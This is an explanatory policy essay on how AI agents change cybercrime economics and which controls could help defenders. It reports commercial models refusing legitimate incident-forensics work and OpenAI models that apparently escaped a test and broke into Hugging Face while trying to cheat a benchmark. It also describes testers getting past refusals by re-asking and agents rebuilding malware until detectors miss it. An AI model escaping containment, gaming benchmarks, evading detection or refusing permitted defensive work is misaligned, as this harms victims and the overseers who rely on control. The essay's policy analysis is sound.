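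Resellers could also check customers' identities. The operators who attacked retailers and payment companies both bought access to their models through OpenRouter, which could have asked who they were and why they needed so many tokens. A refused customer could go to another reseller or rent computers and run an open-weight model on them. That takes time and skill, so it would hold back beginners more than experienced criminals.

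### Defenders whom the refusals stop

Security staff often need to ask a model the same questions that attackers do. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. To find out what the agent had done, staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it there also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

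Supporters of open-weight models often cite this case. Forlini reports that the open model helped fend off the attack, but Hugging Face says its own monitoring had already caught the intrusion and the model helped reconstruct it. Hugging Face added that the case was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. The attackers turned out to be closed models from OpenAI that had broken out of a test and were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

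AI developers can reduce this burden by checking who defenders are and giving them fuller access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security firms such as Ridge Security, which can use Claude to exploit weaknesses during its security tests, according to Futurum Group's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organizations early use of its hacking-capable models to find and fix flaws, The Next Web reports. A dental practice won't apply to either program, so it benefits only if its software suppliers take part and it installs their fixes.

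Governments can also restrict access too broadly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter opposing the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, said the order set a precedent that American models can't do defensive research.

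### The dispute over open-weight models

When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no account for anyone to close. The developer can train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can usually undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few requests from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

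So the safeguards on closed models give defenders time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones on hacking in October 2026. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened after July. AISI calls the gap preparation time, in which defenders who have the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before criminals get similar ability without the safeguards.

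A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of an open model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
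|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The benefit of cutting the model's success rate from 90.5% to 81% depends on why the model fails. If it fails by chance, an attacker needs about 12% more attempts per success, which adds less than 40 cents at $3 an attempt. If it fails because it can't exploit some flaws, the share it can't exploit has doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and more attempts won't help.

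Criminals can still use DeepSeek's model, as the operator who attacked retailers did. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that advance the limit of hacking ability. To slow criminals down, the other developers of strong open models would also have to curb their models' hacking ability. Some may be required to, because China has proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware. The draft was still open for comment in October, and it might not cover an open-weight model that is good at programming in general.

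In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Microsoft's copy is titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers accept that nobody can recall a released model or easily trace altered copies, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people looking for flaws will find and fix more of them. Many signers sell or use open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

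Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied that the opposite seems at least as likely. As an example of attackers gaining more than defenders, he says someone might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because the criminals are unlikely to be lawful American businesses and would ignore the ban. He wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but says they would work only if other countries, including China, joined in.

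In computer security, a few skilled people with a good open model can find a flaw in shared software and write the repair for everyone. That favors defenders if firms install repairs quickly. If firms take months, criminals have months to attack them using the same model. The letter's signers may therefore be right about companies with security staff, and Amodei about the rest.

### Card networks, ransoms and exchanges

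The action against spam sellers shows how well a payment control can work. Spammers could replace a blocked web address or a seized computer within hours, but their customers paid by card, so the online shops needed a bank to accept the payments. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software they studied.

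Drug and software companies used this weakness. They bought from the shops to learn which bank was involved, then complained to the card network, which could make the bank drop the seller. McCoy and colleagues (2012) followed this campaign over two years in *Priceless* and found that sellers lost their bank accounts and struggled to replace them. Some stopped selling counterfeit software. Others began screening their customers to keep investigators out, which must also have turned away some buyers. The campaign was cheap, and the companies that paid for it gained directly because each closed shop had competed with them by selling fakes of their products.

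Card theft has no such payer. Banks can reduce the thief's gain by canceling cards once they know which ones were stolen. But if replacing a card costs $5, replacing the 600,000 cards taken from online retailers would cost $3 million, at least 160 times what the operator spent on the campaign.

Victims pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, so card networks can't block the payments. Governments can instead forbid victims to pay. In July 2025 Britain announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and some American states already forbid public agencies to pay.

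The model of a million firms illustrates the effect of fewer payments. Suppose one firm in 1,000 would pay an attacker $10,000, and an attack costs $25. Attackers then go after 80,000 firms and collect from 656. If a third of the paying firms stop paying, attackers go after about 51,000 and collect from 380. The number of victims who pay falls by 42%, more than a third, because attackers also give up on some firms that would still have paid. But about 51,000 firms still face an attack, and those that are breached and can't buy back their files may lose more than the ransom.

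A ban that covers only public bodies would do less, because criminals can easily tell a town council from a company. A crew limited by human hours would have shifted its time from councils to other victims. With agents, the crew is probably attacking those victims already, so a partial ban may now push fewer attacks onto companies than it once would have.

Controls on exchanges have so far moved the business more than they have reduced it. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange popular with ransomware gangs, in April 2022, but the exchange kept operating until police seized its servers in March 2025. A successor, Grinex, soon opened, and the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2025. The vendors on Huione, the marketplace for launderers, also moved elsewhere after it closed. Launderers can move because they need only somebody willing to exchange money, whereas spam sellers needed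 one of a few banks. Each closure may still raise launderers' fees, and a lasting rise would be the best sign that the controls work.

### How long a takedown lasts

Police and internet companies also shut down the servers and services that criminals use. In November 2008 two carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers ran several large botnets. Google measured a 70% drop in spam, but the volume was back to its old level by March 2009.

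In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of attack records to measure the effect of police action on services that knock websites offline for a fee. They found that closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly. A coordinated American operation in December 2018, which closed several services and included arrests, reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. When a popular forum closed its market for these services, attacks fell for 13 weeks.

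A one-third reduction in attacks for ten weeks prevents about three weeks' worth of attacks. To keep attacks down all year, police would need about five such operations. If agents rebuild the servers and find new hosts, and recovery takes two weeks, police would need 26 operations, each preventing less than a week's worth of attacks.

Criminals and spies have begun to automate the work of evading detection. Anthropic describes a group it links to Russian intelligence that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Each new detection used to gain defenders time, because somebody had to rewrite the tool. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders.

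Arrests may become more valuable, because one person can now do what used to take a crew. Arresting the hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites would have stopped the whole campaign. But Murphy and Stone expect attackers to become harder to identify, since agents keep no regular hours and show fewer of the personal habits that investigators look for. The operators of 2026 left their servers open, though, and careless attackers will probably keep making such mistakes.

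### Firms that can't respond at machine speed

Software makers usually have a fix for a flaw ready long before most customers install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, says makers met its deadline of 90 days, or a short extension, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Murphy and Stone conclude that AI tools that write fixes faster won't help much, because the delay is in installing the fixes.

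Murphy and Stone call firms with old systems and few security staff *trailing-edge organizations*. In the 2025 edition of the British government's survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such firms may not know what software they run. In March 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, learned of a serious flaw in software it used and repaired most of its systems within days. It relied on employees to remember which machines had the software, and they missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July.

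Equifax was a large company with security staff, but smaller firms may depend on somebody else to make repairs. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the makers of web servers fixed it quickly, but owners of industrial equipment that contained the same code waited weeks for an update. Some never got one because the equipment's maker had gone out of business.

Agents shorten the time a firm has to install a repair before criminals can attack the flaw, so even careful firms can be exposed. Suppose criminals need 30 days after a repair comes out to write a working attack. A firm that installs the repair after 14 days is never exposed, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If an agent writes the attack on the day the repair comes out, the first firm is exposed for 14 days and the second for 60.

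Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Users could not have avoided the risk by updating promptly, because the update was not yet available. Only the browser's maker can close that gap, by publishing the fix and the update together.

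AI can help these firms too, for example by listing every device and program on a network, which might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But each company's network is different, so somebody has to fit the tool to it. Equifax had already spent two years trying to modernize its security when it was attacked. Six or seven months to prepare may be enough for a browser maker, but it is too short for a firm like Equifax.

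### Why a firm spends too little

A firm that ignores security may be making a sensible decision for itself, because other people bear much of the loss. The WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses worldwide, though victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but some of the harm fell on people who had no say in when to install it, such as patients of Britain's National Health Service.

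A hypothetical firm has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $50,000 and its customers $150,000. It could halve that risk for $3,000 a year. Doing so would cut the firm's own losses by an average of only $1,250 a year, so it declines. But it would cut the combined losses of the firm and its customers by an average of $5,000 a year, so declining leaves them $2,000 a year worse off overall.

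If agents raise the chance of a breach to 15%, the same measures save the firm $3,750, so it has a reason to buy them without outside pressure. But thousands of other firms will reach the same conclusion at about the same time, and security specialists are already scarce. If the price doubles to $6,000, the firm declines again. Murphy and Stone urge firms to invest before the attacks arrive mainly for this reason.

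### Moving the cost

Legal liability makes firms pay for harm to others. If the firm in the example still faced a 5% risk and had to cover half of its customers' losses, halving the risk would save it $3,125, slightly more than the $3,000 cost. Murphy and Stone propose giving people a right to sue when a company loses their data after failing to follow reasonable practices, and setting a legal minimum for what counts as reasonable. They expect this to work mainly on large companies, because small ones may not know they could be sued.

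Lawmakers could also hold software makers liable for flaws, since a maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. It covers harm to individuals, so a shop that loses money to a flaw in its payment software can't claim under it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared code, though, and they might stop if broader liability meant they could be sued.

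Insurers can set conditions, such as a second proof of identity for every login, and can charge more to firms that don't meet them. They also see thousands of claims, so they know better than any one firm which measures work. But an insurer that covers only the firm's own loss has the same $1,250 at stake as the firm, so it won't offer a $3,000 discount. Insurance closes the gap only when the law also makes the firm liable to its customers and the policy covers that liability. But a policy that pays ransoms makes the firm a better target.

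Safer default settings require the least work from the people they protect. Many people put off installing updates, but a program that updates itself doesn't need them to act. Online services can go further, because the supplier repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install. However, an automatic update can break a customer's other software, and the supplier has to test updates and take the blame when something fails. Defaults reduce the number of viable targets, the input that mattered most in the calculation for a million firms. They are also the only control here that replaces defenders' labor rather than adding to it.

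Public money can cover what remains. In the example, a subsidy of $1,750 would persuade the firm to spend the $3,000 and prevent an average of $3,750 a year in losses to its customers. An American executive order of June 2026 does little toward this, and none of the provisions described here pays a small firm to replace an old server. The order tells officials to check whether existing grants can support AI tools that find flaws, hire more federal security specialists and prioritize prosecuting crimes committed with AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It also sets up early access to new models for trusted partners but rules out compulsory licensing of models under that scheme, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

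Murphy and Stone recommend subsidizing security audits for small firms, but an audit helps only if somebody acts on it. Years before the theft, auditors gave Equifax a list of eight weaknesses in how it installed repairs and recommended automatic tools and a complete inventory of its systems. The company set deadlines for the work and missed them. A small firm without technical staff is even less likely to act on such a list, so a subsidy would probably do more good if it also paid for the repairs.
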